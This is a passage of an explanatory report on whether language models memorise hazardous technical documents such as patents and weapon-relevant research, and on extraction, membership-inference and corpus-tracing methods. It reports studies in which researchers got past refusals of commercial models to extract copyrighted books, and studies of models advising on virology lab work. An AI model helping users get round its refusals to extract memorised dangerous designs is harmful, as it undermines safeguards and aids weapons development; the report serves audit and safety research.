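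Freilich did not do the experiments to test whether the predictions were wrong, so her evidence is indirect. Adding one prophetic example to a patent raised the odds that the owner would abandon it within about four years by 9%, and adding twenty raised them by almost 35%, perhaps because someone had tried the experiments and they had failed. This is weak support, because owners also give up patents for purely commercial reasons. A stronger reason for doubt is that nobody seems to check the predictions. Freilich read the files of 100 patents whose examples were all prophetic and which examiners had at first rejected for lack of enablement or usefulness. She found no discussion of the prophetic examples in any file.

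Scientists who cite patents seldom notice when the examples are hypothetical. Freilich randomly sampled 100 patents that had only prophetic examples and had been cited in scientific publications, then checked how one publication cited each patent. In 99 cases, the citation did not make clear that the work was hypothetical. The one author who did make this clear was a named inventor on 34 patents and applications.

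This matters for language models because the verb tense that marks a result as predicted is easily lost. If a model's training data included both the patent and a paper that cites it, the same prediction would appear once in the present tense and once as a fact. A paraphrase can easily turn "the compound reduces" into "the compound reduced". Freilich and Ouellette point out that translation can also lose the tense, which is a risk for the machine-translated patents in corpora such as C4. Chemical databases spread the problem too. Freilich mentions one with 15 million structures that software had extracted from patents.

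Clearer labels would solve much of this. Freilich and Ouellette interviewed 26 professional patent drafters, and those who used prophetic examples agreed that a patent would be just as strong if it labelled them as predictions. Several suggested that leaving them unlabelled might impress investors. The patent office reminded applicants in July 2021 to distinguish real examples from theoretical ones, according to Oblon's *Prophetic "Examples" Past, Present and Future* (2021), but this doesn't change the decades of patents already published.

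Language models may now be adding to the supply of unreliable patents. Stanford Law School's *Patent Disclosures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment in which researchers asked ChatGPT-4o, a model from 2024, and two specialised drafting tools to write patent texts for four technologies in fluid dynamics. The texts for the two existing technologies contained some errors but generally had enough detail for a skilled researcher to build the invention. None of the tools found a workable solution for the two hypothetical technologies, but they still produced credible-looking descriptions that would often have satisfied an examiner. Newer models may do better, but texts like these could still end up in later training data, where software would have trouble telling them from patents on inventions that exist.

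### What researchers get out of patents

Many researchers still learn from patents. In 2010 Ouellette sent a survey to 1,078 nanotechnology researchers, most of whom had written prominent papers, and analysed 211 replies. Of those who replied, 64% had read at least part of someone else's patent for their research. Among the readers who had looked for technical information, 60% had found something useful. Some of them said that patents included practical details and recipes that journal articles left out.

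Far fewer of the patent readers, only 38%, said that they or another researcher in the field could recreate the inventions without additional information, and several of them qualified their answer. Others complained that the patents left out small tricks, sometimes on purpose. These percentages are rough because the survey covered a single field and had a 20% response rate, and most respondents were giving an opinion rather than reporting an attempt.

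Ouellette also asked a physicist who had built a tiny vibrating device from a carbon nanotube to read four patents and applications on similar devices. The physicist thought only one gave enough information for a skilled person to reproduce the invention. She called another a good place to start, although it solved none of the problems her team had run into.

Researchers probably read patents more in the fields that matter most for chemical and biological weapons. A later survey by Ouellette found that researchers in biotechnology and chemistry use patents as a technical source more than those in other fields do. Freilich cites the survey as finding that 78% of academic scientists read patents.

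### Skill that stays off the page

The missing tricks are what sociologists call tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing or from others and seldom write down. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the best-known case for its importance to weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed American weapon designers and studied how the bomb had spread from country to country. The designers relied on computer models but needed experience to judge when to trust the results. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons and the designers trained no successors, the weapons would in a limited sense be "uninvented", because a later generation would have to reinvent part of the work even with the documents in hand.

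One of their examples is the Soviet bomb, which took four years after the war to test even though Soviet scientists had detailed information from spies and set out to copy an American design. But the Soviet Union also had to build the industry that produced the nuclear material, so the delay may have come from a lack of factories rather than a lack of skill.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley extended the argument to biological weapons in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), drawing on interviews with former Soviet and American weapons scientists. Living organisms vary, so a procedure that works in one laboratory may fail in another. She describes a Soviet plant that received written procedures and experienced staff from another site but still took years to get production working. She also blames secrecy and poor management, which kept people from sharing what they knew. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo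 had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks in the early 1990s caused no known deaths.

Critics reply that much of this skill is now easier to obtain. Researchers publish step-by-step protocols and film their techniques, companies sell services that once required an in-house specialist, and machines do some of the work that used to require manual skill. They also argue that the needs of a state that wanted a dependable arsenal in the 1970s are a poor guide to what a small group would need for one attack. These are good points, but someone still has to choose the right service, get past the supplier's checks and notice when a result is wrong.

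The disagreement is about whether tacit knowledge can't be put into words or people just haven't written it down in one place. A language model can't pass on a feel for the work, but it might gather advice scattered over thousands of papers and forum posts.

The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) contains 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, many with images, which virologists wrote to be hard to answer from a textbook or a web search. Expert virologists with internet access correctly answered 22% on average of the questions they were given, which were matched to their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, answered 44% correctly. The result suggests that models can supply some advice that people usually get from experienced colleagues. It doesn't show that a beginner could carry out the advice, which only laboratory trials can measure.

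In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue that safety assessments have relied too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier, because someone developing biological weapons can get much of what they need in words. They reported that three models from 2024 could accurately guide a user through a demanding virology task. However, they assessed the quality of the guidance without having a novice follow it in a lab.

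### What a corpus can contain

Saying that a corpus "contains a weapon design" can mean four quite different things. The copier patents offer harmless examples of each.

A corpus may contain a complete design, such as Carlson's patent, with enough detail for a reader with the right skills to build the device. Whether a design is complete depends on the reader. A document that was enough for the engineers at Battelle might have been useless to a hobbyist, so a claim that a corpus contains a complete weapon design should specify who could build the weapon from it.

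A patent may also describe only a component, such as an improved selenium plate for a copier, without explaining the rest of the machine. An auditor checking dual-use patents for relevance to weapons will often put them in this group. A single component may be harmless, but a corpus that describes many of them gives a model more to combine.

A principle is even more general. For example, any physics textbook might mention that some materials conduct electricity better in the light. Developers can't realistically remove such principles from training data, because they would have to remove most of science.

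Finally, a corpus may contain an unreliable account, which describes a design that would not work. A prophetic example about a plate of metallic selenium, with invented results, would read much like a report of a real experiment. A model could memorise it perfectly and reproduce it in confident language. An auditor shouldn't assume that a flawed account is harmless, because an expert might spot the mistake and correct it.

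What public patents and papers reveal probably differs by type of weapon. The patent bar and classification remove so much about nuclear weapons that most of what remains is likely to be principles and civilian components. The law removes less of the science underlying chemical and biological weapons, so protection depends more on know-how that authors left out, and it weakens if a model can supply that know-how.

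## Testing whether a model has memorised a document

The standard way to find out whether a model has memorised a document is to give it the beginning of a passage and see whether it produces the rest. To test for Carlson's xerography patent, a researcher could enter 50 tokens from the description as a prompt and compare the model's next 50 tokens with the patent's. A word-for-word match on text that nobody could have guessed is strong evidence of memorisation.

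The tester needs a copy of the document to run an extraction test. The test can confirm that a model has memorised a text someone already has, but it can't list everything dangerous that the model has memorised.

### From one attempt to many

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) defines the yes-or-no version of this test, called discoverable extraction. The software usually picks the most probable token at every step (greedy sampling), and the passage counts as extractable if the continuation matches exactly. Developers who publish memorisation rates for new models mostly use this version. It takes little compute, but it can miss passages the model has very nearly memorised.

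In one of Hayes and colleagues' examples, from the 12-billion-parameter version of Pythia, the most probable token was correct for the first 36 tokens of the continuation. The correct 37th token ranked second, so greedy sampling picked a different one and never returned to the original text. Sampling instead from the 40 most probable tokens at each step had a 16.2% chance of reproducing the whole passage.

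Someone who can ask repeatedly therefore has better odds than the yes-or-no test suggests. If a model produces the passage with probability q per sample, it fails with probability 1 − q, and it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − q)^n. So:

P(at least one copy in n samples) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of correctly continuing a chosen passage from Carlson's patent (an invented figure), so q = 0.001. With 1,000 samples:

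1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 1 − 0.368 ≈ 63%

A thousand samples contain one copy on average, but more than a third of batches of that size contain none. Solving the formula for n shows that a tester needs n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q) samples to have probability p of getting at least one copy. Here that is 2,302 samples for a 90% chance and 4,603 for a 99% chance.

Testers don't need to draw all these samples if they can see the model's probabilities. They can run the whole passage through the model once and multiply the probabilities of the correct tokens. Hayes and colleagues checked this calculation on 250 Wikipedia passages by generating 1,000 samples for each, and the results matched. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to a newer kind of model that fills in its text over a series of steps. Outsiders testing a commercial chatbot often can't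 see the probabilities, so they have to sample.

The reported rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia models on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron that were in the models' training dataset, the Pile. Greedy sampling extracted 1.3% of the emails from the 2.8-billion-parameter model, while repeated sampling could eventually extract up to 9.04%. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. But the greedy rate can also overstate how much someone would extract in only a few attempts. On the smaller model, the share of emails with at least an even chance of extraction exceeded the greedy rate only after more than 17 samples per email.

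The number of attempts a test should allow depends on what someone wants to extract. Hayes and colleagues point out that a thief can check a credit card number elsewhere, so one correct answer in a thousand would still be useful to him. A technical design is harder to check, because anyone able to pick the one true copy out of a thousand plausible continuations would probably already need the document or a good deal of expertise. A passage from a design is therefore much more worrying if the model reproduces it half the time than if it does so once in a thousand tries.

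### Choosing passages and judging a match

Testing a single passage can't show whether a model has memorised the useful part of a document, because it might have memorised a patent's opening summary but none of the detailed description. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the *Harry Potter* result, moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time. This gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*, and would give about 3,900 for an average patent in the Common Pile, which has 9,700 tokens, or very roughly 39,000 characters. The results show where the memorised stretches are, so an expert can judge whether they include anything useful.

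Cooper and colleagues counted a 50-token continuation as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, the same as q in the worked example. Reaching that threshold requires an average probability of about 87% per token. The probability of the whole passage falls quickly with length. At 90% per token, a model produces a 50-token continuation about 0.5% of the time and a 100-token one only 0.003% of the time.

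For this reason, a tiny probability of copying a whole page exactly doesn't mean the page is safe. Greedy sampling can still reproduce it if the correct token is usually the most probable one. Cooper and colleagues add that later work, using a single attempt and no random sampling, often extracted nearly exact copies of passages close to the 0.1% threshold.

Counting only exact matches also understates memorisation. Lemley and Cooper explain that a model can memorise several versions of a passage that differ only in punctuation or minor syntax. The probability is then split among them, so each version looks less likely than it would alone. Hayes and colleagues offer a looser test that accepts any output within a set distance of the original. Such distances suit novels better than technical text, because changing a comma and changing a digit count as equally small edits, but the wrong digit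 could ruin a design. A tester ought to check the numbers separately.

Scanning errors in old patents can also hide memorisation. A model that had memorised a scan containing the misspelling "photcconductive" would give the correct spelling a low probability, and one such token can greatly lower the probability of the whole passage. If the correct spelling had a 1% chance and every other token was certain, the passage would have a probability of 1%. It makes sense to test the scanned text as well as a clean copy.

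### What makes memorisation more likely

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that the share of text they could extract rose with the size of the model, the number of times the text appeared in the corpus and the length of the prompt. Each relationship was roughly log-linear, meaning that every tenfold increase added about the same amount. When they repeated the analysis on other families of models, including one trained on C4, extraction again rose with model size. The effect of repetition was less consistent, which they attributed to peculiarities of the training sets.

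Hayes and colleagues found the same pattern with model size in Pythia. The greedy extraction rate for the Enron emails rose from 0.76% with one billion parameters to 3.07% with 12 billion. They also found that models were more likely to reproduce phone numbers that appeared more often in the Pile, and that greedy tests missed more of the extractable text as repetition increased.

Repetition matters a great deal for patents because the same description can appear in many documents. An inventor who wants protection in several countries files an application in each, and lawyers call the resulting group a patent family. In the United States, a published application and the patent that follows it usually share a description, and the inventor can reuse it in later applications called continuations. Each document may also appear on several websites.

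A model that trained on only a small share of a patent collection may still have trained on a particular description, because several documents can contain the same one. The Comma model trained on about a quarter of its patent documents, so if four documents in the collection share a description, it would have trained on that description about once on average. Software that removes duplicates may not catch all four, because their claims can differ even when their descriptions are the same. Translations of foreign patents in the same family repeat the technical content but are less likely to reinforce the model's memory of the exact wording.

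A longer prompt often draws out more memorised text, but it doesn't change what the model has memorised, since the weights stay the same. With patents, a long prompt might already contain the target passage, because the claims often repeat sentences from the description. The model could then copy the passage from the prompt without having memorised it.

### What tests on books have found

Most of the detailed work on individual documents concerns books, because of copyright lawsuits. Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download, in more than 3,000 experiments. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers are known to have used. Most models had not memorised most of the books, either in whole or in part.

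However, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter* and *1984* almost entirely. An older and smaller model, Llama 1 30B, had about a 35% chance of correctly continuing one quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, so a user would need fewer than three attempts on average. Most earlier studies had reported only a model's average memorisation rate, which doesn't show whether the model has memorised a particular book or weapon document. A model that has memorised 1% of its corpus may have memorised all of one hazardous paper and none of another.

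The models above lacked the safeguards of a commercial product. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in long, nearly exact stretches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The Gemini and Grok models complied with direct requests, but the researchers had to get past refusals from the other two.

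Extraction worked unusually well on *Harry Potter*. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven copyrighted books and recovered 10% or less in most experiments. They used different settings for each model and warn against ranking the models by these figures. All four models are now old, and developers may have changed their training and safeguards since. The results still show that a commercial model can have nearly a whole book in its weights, and that its safeguards may not stop users from extracting the text.

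A model is probably less likely to have memorised a patent than a famous novel, which people quote all over the web. *Sandman Slim*, which resisted extraction, may be a better comparison for an obscure patent. But neither study tested patents, and Cooper and colleagues say that researchers don't fully understand why models memorise some texts and not others, so it would be unwise to assume that a model hasn't memorised a particular patent because it is obscure.

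### How much text a model can hold

A model's size limits how much of its corpus it can memorise. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this limit in bits by training small models on strings of random tokens. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can only get better at predicting them by memorising them.

A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because probable tokens take few bits to store. If a model gives a passage probability q, an ideal compression program based on that model needs −log₂(q) bits to store the passage. Morris and colleagues measured memorisation as the number of bits in the random strings minus the number needed to store them using the trained model. As they added more strings, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

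For a model with 8 billion parameters, that gives:

8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 gigabytes

Morris and colleagues mention a real model of this size that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and they put its corpus at about 7 terabytes. That is less than four bits per token, far too few for raw English text (about 32 bits per token) but plausible for well-compressed text. The compressed size is the right one to use here because a model doesn't need to use capacity to store what it can already predict. On these figures, the model could store about 0.05% of its corpus.

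The following table extends the calculation to larger models, assuming the same corpus. Its last column uses a much lower estimate of 0.8 bits per parameter.

| Parameters | Capacity at 3.6 bits each | Share of the corpus | Share at 0.8 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 3.6 GB | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| 70 billion | 31.5 GB | 0.45% | 0.1% |
| 1 trillion | 450 GB | 6.4% | 1.4% |

Even the largest of these models is too small to memorise more than a small part of its corpus, but that part could include the document in question. At the same rate of compression, an average patent would take about 36,000 bits, or 4.5 kilobytes. The 8-billion-parameter model would have room for about 800,000 such patents if it held nothing else.

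The estimates for large models are very rough. Morris and colleagues measured capacity on models with at most 20 million parameters, hundreds of times smaller than the smallest model in the table. Their models also trained on each random string hundreds of times, whereas a large model may train on a given web page only once or twice. With real text, Morris and colleagues found that models memorised less of each sample and learned more general patterns as the training set grew.

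Other experiments give different numbers. The 0.8 bits comes from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which used random labels and a different model design. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter from made-up facts, and treats 2 to 4 bits as the plausible range. Numerical precision has a smaller effect. When Morris and colleagues doubled the bits used to store each parameter, capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

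### Ruling out text that anyone could predict

A model can produce a training passage without having memorised it. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, give the example of counting from 1 to 1,000. Many models can do this, but that doesn't show that they have memorised a particular page of numbers. Patents are full of stock legal phrases, which a model could also reproduce without having memorised a particular patent.

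A simple control is to run the test on similar text that the model can't have seen. Hayes and colleagues compared the Enron emails with 10,000 emails from a 2007 spam collection. They found that 4.4% of the Enron emails had at least a 90% chance of being extracted within 500,000 samples, compared with 0.3% of the spam. This is good evidence that most of the Enron matches came from memorisation. The comparison is imperfect because office email and spam are different kinds of writing, and one may be easier to predict.

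For a patent, the best comparison would be patents in the same field published after the model's knowledge cutoff. The tester would have to leave out continuations, because a newly published one can contain a description that is many years old.

*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) offers a control that needs only the model itself. An ordinary extraction test measures P(s|p), the probability of a continuation s after its own prompt p. The paper also estimates P(s), the average probability of s after thousands of unrelated prompts from the training data. It counts the passage as memorised only if both P(s|p) and the ratio P(s|p) / P(s) are high.

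In their example, a model might complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". This name is a common placeholder, so it is likely after many prompts and its ratio is low. A suffix that is likely after one prompt and almost impossible after any other gets a high ratio. In a patent, a stock phrase from the claims would score low, and an unusual sentence about how the machine works would score high if the model had memorised it.

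In experiments on two families of models, Llama and OPT, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that ordinary tests would have classified as memorised failed the control. Short continuations that consisted of names had the highest failure rates. Even among passages that occurred only once in the Pile, about 40% of the apparent cases failed. The proportion of extractable text that passed the control also tended to fall as models got bigger, so a larger model's greater ability to reproduce text doesn't all come from memorising specific passages.

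These percentages depend on the threshold the researchers set for the ratio. Tiwari and colleagues recalculate it for each model, using text they know is easy to predict, and acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a fixed rate of false alarms. The method is untested on chatbots, since later training changes what counts as a typical prompt.

A passage that fails the control isn't good evidence that the model memorised this document, but the model may still know the information in it, which matters when that information is dangerous. For example, "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski" scores low, though the model probably learned Jaworski's name and job from its corpus as a whole rather than from one particular page.

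### Comparing with a model that never saw the document

A more direct control is to train two models, one with the document and one without it, and compare how well they predict it. Researchers call the difference counterfactual memorisation. Morris and colleagues express a similar comparison in bits. Suppose the model under test assigns a 50-token passage a probability of 0.001, or about 10 bits. A reference model that never trained on the passage assigns each token a probability of 0.5, or 50 bits in all. The model under test has then memorised about 40 bits of the passage.

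Retraining a large model for every document would be too expensive. Tiwari and colleagues had to retrain a small model 50 times to test 50 passages. Their ratio, which takes less computation, agreed fairly well with the counterfactual measure (correlation 0.71). An existing model trained on a different corpus can also serve as the reference, but they warn that accurate estimates are hard to get this way.

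Ghosh and colleagues think the counterfactual test is too lenient. They compare the trained model's prediction of a passage with the best prediction that a model trained without the passage makes at any point in its training. In their experiments with artificial languages, the most frequent strings were memorised first according to ordinary tests, but the order reversed under both the counterfactual test and their stricter one. Frequent strings resembled much of the other training text, so a model could predict them well without having seen them. Repetition can therefore make a text easier to extract even when the model's ability to reproduce it depends little on any one copy.

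Removing a document from the training data may not stop a model from reproducing it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Ken Liu and colleagues took out passages that an earlier model had completed, then trained new models. The new models could still complete some of the missing passages word for word. Near-duplicates and overlapping fragments had stayed in the corpus, and a model can piece a passage together from those. Tiwari and colleagues saw something similar when they trained small models on different mixtures of exact copies and altered versions of a text. The models relied more on the exact copies to reproduce the text when there were fewer altered versions.

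So a successful extraction doesn't always show that the exact document was in the corpus. With patents, the text might have come from another member of the family. That would make little difference to someone who wanted the design, but a developer who had deleted one copy would be wrong to think that the job was done. (Retraining on filtered data can also test which abilities survive the removal, which is a separate matter from wording.)

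Another test needs neither the model's probabilities nor a second model. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) make small changes to a prompt and measure how much worse the output becomes. In one example, GPT-4o's completion of a Shakespeare poem collapsed after minor changes, while its completion of a recent BBC text got worse gradually. A sudden drop in quality suggests that the model was relying on the exact wording. But the researchers, who mainly studied code-writing models, point out that the model might also not understand the subject well enough to handle the changed prompt. The test is therefore better for choosing which passages to examine further than for proving memorisation.

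### Membership inference

Membership inference tries to tell, without extracting any text, whether a document was in the corpus. The standard method measures how well the model predicts the document and guesses that it was in the corpus if the score is better than some cutoff.

Membership inference works when a model has trained on little data. In some of Morris and colleagues' experiments, it scored 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, even though extraction recovered nothing. It can detect traces of a document that an extraction test misses.

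The advantage disappears as the corpus grows, because each document has less influence on a model that trains on more text. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the score fell from about 0.96 to 0.55 when the researchers used nine times as much training data. Differences between documents also make the test less reliable, because a plainly written patent that the model has never seen can be easier to predict than a difficult one that it has.

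Morris and colleagues' formula predicts that the method will do no better than chance once a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter. The 8-billion-parameter model in their example trained on nearly 1,900. The prediction is for an average document in a corpus without duplicates, so it may not apply to a patent description that appears dozens of times. Still, anyone who uses this method alone to claim that a large model trained on a particular paper should have to show that the method works on matched documents known to be in or out of the training data.

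The known training documents need to be carefully matched with the documents they are compared against. If all the training documents are from before 2020 and all the others are from after it, a test might score highly by detecting older language, regardless of what the model memorised.

### When a test finds nothing

A failed extraction test is weak evidence that a model has not memorised a document, partly because the tester may have used the wrong version of the text, started in the wrong place or given too short a prompt. Testing the whole document with several prompt lengths makes these explanations less likely, but a better method might still extract the text.

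A refusal is even less informative. GPT-4.1 scored only 4.0% on *Harry Potter*, partly because it refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, so the score doesn't show whether its weights contain the second. A developer can get around this by testing the underlying model before adding safeguards, or by reading the probabilities directly. Outsiders usually can't do either with a commercial model.

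The most important gap is that a model can retain a document's facts without its wording, as may have happened with the hero's names in *Sandman Slim*. A model might fail to reproduce a single sentence of Carlson's patent and still correctly explain how light removes charge from the plate. Encyclopaedias, textbooks and histories of the copier all explain this process, and each adds to what the model learns about it, even if no two use the same words. An extraction test would find no sign that the model had memorised the patent, even though the model could explain the design.

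To test for facts, a researcher has to ask questions and mark the answers. Correct answers about well-known steps show only that the model knows the subject. Correctly giving a detail that appears in only one document is better evidence that the model learned from that document, provided nobody could work the detail out from general knowledge.

Such details are also the ones a model is least likely to retain. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take a model with about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. A model may retain nothing of a detail that appears once in a single patent, but it will almost certainly retain a principle that every textbook explains.

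## Tracing a model's output to documents in the corpus

An extraction test starts with a document, so it can't help someone who has only a worrying answer from a model and wants to find its source. If the model's corpus is open, an investigator can search it for the same wording, search it for the same meaning, or estimate which documents made the answer more probable. Each method takes much more computation than the one before, so it makes sense to search for the wording first.

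### Searching for the same words

Reading trillions of tokens from start to finish for every query would take far too long. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, get around this by sorting the corpus in advance. Imagine a corpus of just two sentences, "light drains the charge from the plate" and "powder sticks to the charged parts of the plate". The software takes the text from each word to the end of its sentence and puts these endings in alphabetical order. For the first sentence, the list is:

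- charge from the plate
- drains the charge from the plate
- from the plate
- light drains the charge from the plate
- plate
- the charge from the plate
- the plate

The entries that start with "the" are now next to each other, so the software only has to find the first and last to count the word's two occurrences. The same method counts phrases of any length. Each look-up halves the part of the list left to search, so about 40 look-ups are enough for a trillion tokens.

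Infini-gram takes under 20 milliseconds on average to count how often a phrase appears in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. It also has a public search page for several open corpora, including C4 and the Pile, so anyone can search them for a sentence from a patent without downloading anything.

Suppose a model outputs "light drains the charge and powder sticks to the plate", which isn't in the corpus. In the sorted list it would go just before "light drains the charge from the plate", and the two share their first four words. The longest match is always with one of the two neighbouring entries, so a single search finds it. Repeating the search from each word of the output finds three matches that aren't part of a longer one: "light drains the charge", "powder sticks to the" and "the plate".

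The match on "the plate" is not very informative. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that filters out such phrases by multiplying the frequencies of the words in each match and keeping the matches with the lowest products. In the toy corpus of 16 words, "the" has a frequency of 4/16 and "plate" 2/16, so their product is 1/32. The product for each of the two longer matches is 1/16,384.

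OLMoTrace keeps about one match for every 20 tokens of output, or 23 for an average answer of 458 tokens. It then fetches up to ten documents for each match, merges overlapping matches, and ranks the documents with BM25, a standard formula for keyword relevance. The search takes about four and a half seconds and covers all 4.6 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 2 32B Instruct, including those from the later training that turned the model into a chatbot.

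A match can't run past a full stop, so even a page copied word for word shows up as a series of separate sentences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the harmless example of a short biography of Celine Dion, where one of the matches is "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began". Any of hundreds of biographies could contain that phrase. Finding many of the matches in one document is much better evidence of copying than finding each in a different document. The true source may also be missing from the results, since the tool picks ten documents at random when a phrase occurs in more than ten.

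### Measuring how much of the wording is new

An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens, and n-gram novelty is the share of an output's n-grams that don't occur in the corpus. If each word counts as one token, the copier sentence has the following scores.

| Length of sequence | Sequences in the output | Not in the corpus | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 2 words | 9 | 2 | 22% |
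| 3 words | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| 4 words | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 5 words | 6 | 6 | 100% |

Every five-word sequence is new, even though both halves of the sentence came almost unchanged from the corpus. The output also leaves out the fact that powder sticks only to the charged parts of the plate, and no novelty score would reveal this omission.

Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, applied this measure to the Pythia models. For comparison, they used Reddit posts and scientific papers that people wrote after the cutoff date of the Pile, the models' training dataset. In the largest model's text, 93% of ten-token sequences were new, compared with 98% in the human text. For two-token sequences, the model's text was more novel, with 8% new compared with 5% in the human text. Larger models copied more, and so did models set to favour their most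 probable tokens. When the largest model always chose the most probable token, only 69% of its ten-token sequences were new. Anyone comparing the novelty of two outputs therefore needs to know the sampling settings.

Longer matches are stronger evidence of copying, but no length is conclusive. Merrill and colleagues estimate that nearly all sequences of 23 or more tokens in newly written text should be absent from the corpus, but they admit that their assumption about how predictable text is may be too strong. Boilerplate is an exception. One 64-token passage from Pythia was the opening of a software licence that occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile. Even the human-written text contained a 66-token match. Investigators should likewise discount stock legal phrases in patents before counting matches.

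A long and unusual match in the full corpus proves that the wording was there for the model to learn, but not that the model took it from that document or needed a source at all. In one OLMoTrace example, a model solved a competition maths problem and the tool found a line of the model's working in a training dataset. The line calculates that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, and anyone who can do the sum might write the same line. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents their tool finds as causes of the output, or as evidence that it is true.

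If a search of the full corpus finds nothing, the output isn't a verbatim copy of anything in it, but it could still be a paraphrase, a recombination or an invention. The search can't match an output to a source in another language. Even when the corpus contains a foreign patent in English, different software may have translated the investigator's copy, so the wording may differ.

Changing a few names can be enough to hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contained a renamed variable. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, it did far worse than a rival method because each new name broke the match and left short fragments that many documents shared. The same problem arises in chemistry. Aspirin is also called acetylsalicylic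 acid and 2-acetoxybenzoic acid, and a model that has read all three names can switch between them. An investigator should search for each name separately, and for the surrounding words without the name.

Phrase counts can also help explain mistakes in a model's output. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) took the 20 most probable tokens at each point in a model's reasoning and checked whether the model gave higher probability to those that most often follow the preceding words in its corpus. In one case, a model miscounted the fruit in a list and wrote "appearing 5 times", and the probabilities closely tracked how common such phrases are. This reliance on common phrases was the leading influence on up to 67% of the wrong tokens. A wrong number in a technical answer may therefore have no source document, so it is not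 enough to show that the corpus contained a faulty design.

### Searching for the same meaning

To find a paraphrase, software has to compare what passages mean. The usual method is to convert each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, define the novelty of an output as its distance from the nearest document in the corpus:

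novelty = the smallest value of (1 − similarity between output and document), over all documents

They applied this to SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with open corpora. They split the corpora into chunks of 512 tokens and embedded each chunk. For every output, they retrieved the 100 nearest chunks, then compared them with the output again, more carefully, in pieces of 50 to 500 tokens.

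The raw scores were misleading. Human writing that was definitely absent from the corpus still looked somewhat similar to it, and how similar depended on the subject and length of the text. Davydov and colleagues therefore divided each model's score by the median score of new human writing of the same kind:

calibrated score = similarity of the model's text ÷ median similarity of new human text

A score of 1 means the model's text is as close to the corpus as fresh human writing, and a higher score means the model's text is closer. The human baseline was 1,210 Reddit posts and scientific papers from outside the corpora for open-ended writing, and the reference answers for question-and-answer tests.

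When SmolLM continued a passage by a human author, it scored about 1. Both families stayed closer to the corpus when they had no passage to continue. They also stayed close to it over much longer stretches than word matching had suggested, as would be expected if much of their output was paraphrase. Correct answers to maths problems were closer to the corpus than correct answers to general questions, because there is a limited number of ways to write out a sum. In SmolLM2, the smaller models were more novel than the larger ones, and models trained to follow instructions were more novel than those without that training.

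A more novel answer isn't necessarily a better one. Asked what happens if you swallow gum, one model replied that it isn't harmful and scored 4.88, very close to the corpus. The version trained to follow instructions gave a more novel answer, which scored 0.51 and warned of a blocked digestive system. The researchers counted both as correct, but the reference answer was that gum passes through, which fits the first reply better. Nonsense also counts as highly novel because it resembles nothing in the corpus, so the researchers removed wrong answers from their question-and-answer results. In a sample of the open-ended writing, they judged up to 16% of a model's texts to be incoherent, but removing these didn't change the overall pattern.

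The ranking also depends on the baseline, and two of the models swapped places in it when the team used a different set of approved answers for the general questions. Davydov and colleagues say their scores are for comparing whole sets of outputs, and that nobody should use them to identify memorised content or make claims about provenance.

An investigator can still use the search stage by reading the nearest documents and ignoring the score. If one of them describes the same mechanism as the output, the idea was in the corpus, even if the model worded it differently. This does not show that the model learned the idea from that document.

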